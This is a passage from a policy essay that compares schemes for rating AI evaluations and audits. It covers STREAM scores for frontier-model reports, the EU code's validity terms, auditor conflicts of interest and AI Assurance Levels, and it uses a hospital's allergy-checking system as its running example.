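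OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These counts include partly satisfied criteria, so 11 criteria could be worth anywhere from 5.5 to 11 points.

A developer that had copied the best practice from all three reports would have at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, 8 of them fully. For example, Google gave uncertainty ranges for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no uncertainty ranges.

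No report even partly satisfied any of the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission is serious because readers can't tell how informative a test was without knowing what that result would be.

Details that seem minor can change a conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better. But the models only had to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's creators required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The original figures may have been correct, but that version of the test was probably too easy to show the difference.

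STREAM grades the report rather than the test, so a developer could run a poor test, describe all its faults and get full marks, though an expert reader could see from the report that the test was poor. If the hospital adapted STREAM, the vendor's report on E2 would have to include an example record, the exact version tested, the number of runs and the number of errors that would have led the vendor to withdraw its claim. The committee could then judge the result much better.

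### The EU code and national guidance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks developers of the riskiest models for rigorous evaluations. It uses three terms that correspond quite well to correctness and relevance:

- Internal validity means that a result is true in the test setting and is not due to faulty methods. This is close to correctness.
- External validity means that a result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. This is part of relevance, which also requires the test to measure the right property.
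- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. This is a way to check correctness, and the ability to check is also part of understandability.

The code sets requirements but does not rate how well a test meets them. It also requires adequately qualified outside evaluators in some cases. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the code specifies when companies need an independent assessment. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to have an outside audit of their compliance every year.

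National guidance often leaves organisations to decide what result is acceptable. *Beyond accuracy*, which includes a review of 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services, found that both the UK and EU documents call for testing and oversight. The UK documents mostly call on public bodies to check their own use of AI. The EU documents assign more of the testing to AI providers, but leave them important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. A hospital under such guidance would still have to choose a limit, such as 1 error in 1,000, and defend it.

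There are good reasons for this freedom, since a hospital knows more about allergies than a ministry does. But even a numerical threshold can have very different effects. Yorke applied one rule to the eight configurations in the experiment on parliamentary questions, under which any output with a confidence score below 0.99 would go to a human reviewer. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs in one configuration and 41.0% in another. Part of this difference may be due to how Yorke extracted the scores, because some came from a point before the model had given its answer. A threshold therefore means little unless the guidance specifies how to measure the score.

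### What the schemes cover

| Scheme | What it assesses | Correctness | Relevance | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels | An audit | How much the auditor verifies | How much of the company the audit covers | No grade, but a standard structure for reports |
| Carnegie Mellon framework | A system and the work behind it | Mainly grades for data, modelling and testing | Grades for the system's purpose and its match to actual use | Grades for documentation and user guidance |
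| Ratings of safety arguments | A type of argument | No separate grade | No separate grade | No grade |
| STREAM | A report on a test | Whether readers learn about methods and uncertainty | Whether readers learn how the test relates to a threat | Whether the report has the details that readers need |
| EU code | A developer's evaluations, without grades | Internal validity and reproducibility | External validity | Reproducibility, in part |

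STREAM comes closest to grading understandability, but it checks whether information is present and not whether anyone understands it.

### Who pays the rater

A company that wants a good rating often chooses and pays the rater. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research that found such incentives bias financial audits in favour of management. Many AI assessors are small organisations that could come to depend on one large client, and their staff may own shares in a company they assess or hope to work there.

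A company can also inflate its rating by hiring several auditors and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company deserves a 3, and each auditor has a 20% chance of giving it a 4. If the company hires three auditors who judge independently, its chance of getting at least one 4 rises to 49%, even if every auditor is honest.

Outside evaluators already have less power than the companies they evaluate. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest and a lack of uniform rules. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and that both sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic has since said that it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

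*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of how AI systems fit together. It found that most had no independent outside auditor and that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

Generous labels are another form of inflation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the company's agreements with four evaluators but argues that they don't meet that promise. OpenAI itself describes giving evaluators "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. Similarly, the label "industry-leading" in the Carnegie Mellon matrix sounds impressive even if the whole industry is doing badly.

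Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees accounting firms in the US. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

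These protections are weakest at AAL-1, the level that Brundage and colleagues recommend as a minimum and where most companies would start. AAL-1 auditors mainly have to disclose conflicts of interest, and the company may still pay them. They also rely heavily on what the company tells them, which would make an auditor's dependence on the company especially worrying. It would be better to introduce independent payment earlier, perhaps through a shared fund.

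The designers have interests of their own. Some designers of the AALs work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage's institute, AVERI, has received money from an AI insurance company and from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is not trying to become an auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. The Carnegie Mellon team received funding through a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC. These interests don't make the schemes wrong, but they are a good reason for people with no stake in the schemes to test whether they work.

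### Grades of the audit and grades of the system

A reader could easily mistake an AAL for a safety rating, much as buyers may mistake a Common Criteria level for a measure of security, because a higher level looks like a better score and a company is unlikely to advertise an audit that went badly. Brundage and colleagues also expect companies to fix problems before the auditors publish. This makes the product safer, but readers of the final report may not learn how many problems the company had missed before the audit.

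Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning, and findings to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. These requirements would help people who read the report, but people who see only the level on a sales page could still be misled. A stricter rule would forbid companies from publishing the level without the main conclusion, the version examined and the date.

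Suppose the company that developed the vendor's language model advertises that it has been "audited at AAL-2". The auditors might have concluded that the company's security was poor. Or they might have found that the model had excellent protection against cyberattacks, but the vendor has since replaced that model. Either way, the hospital would not know how often the system gets an allergy wrong.
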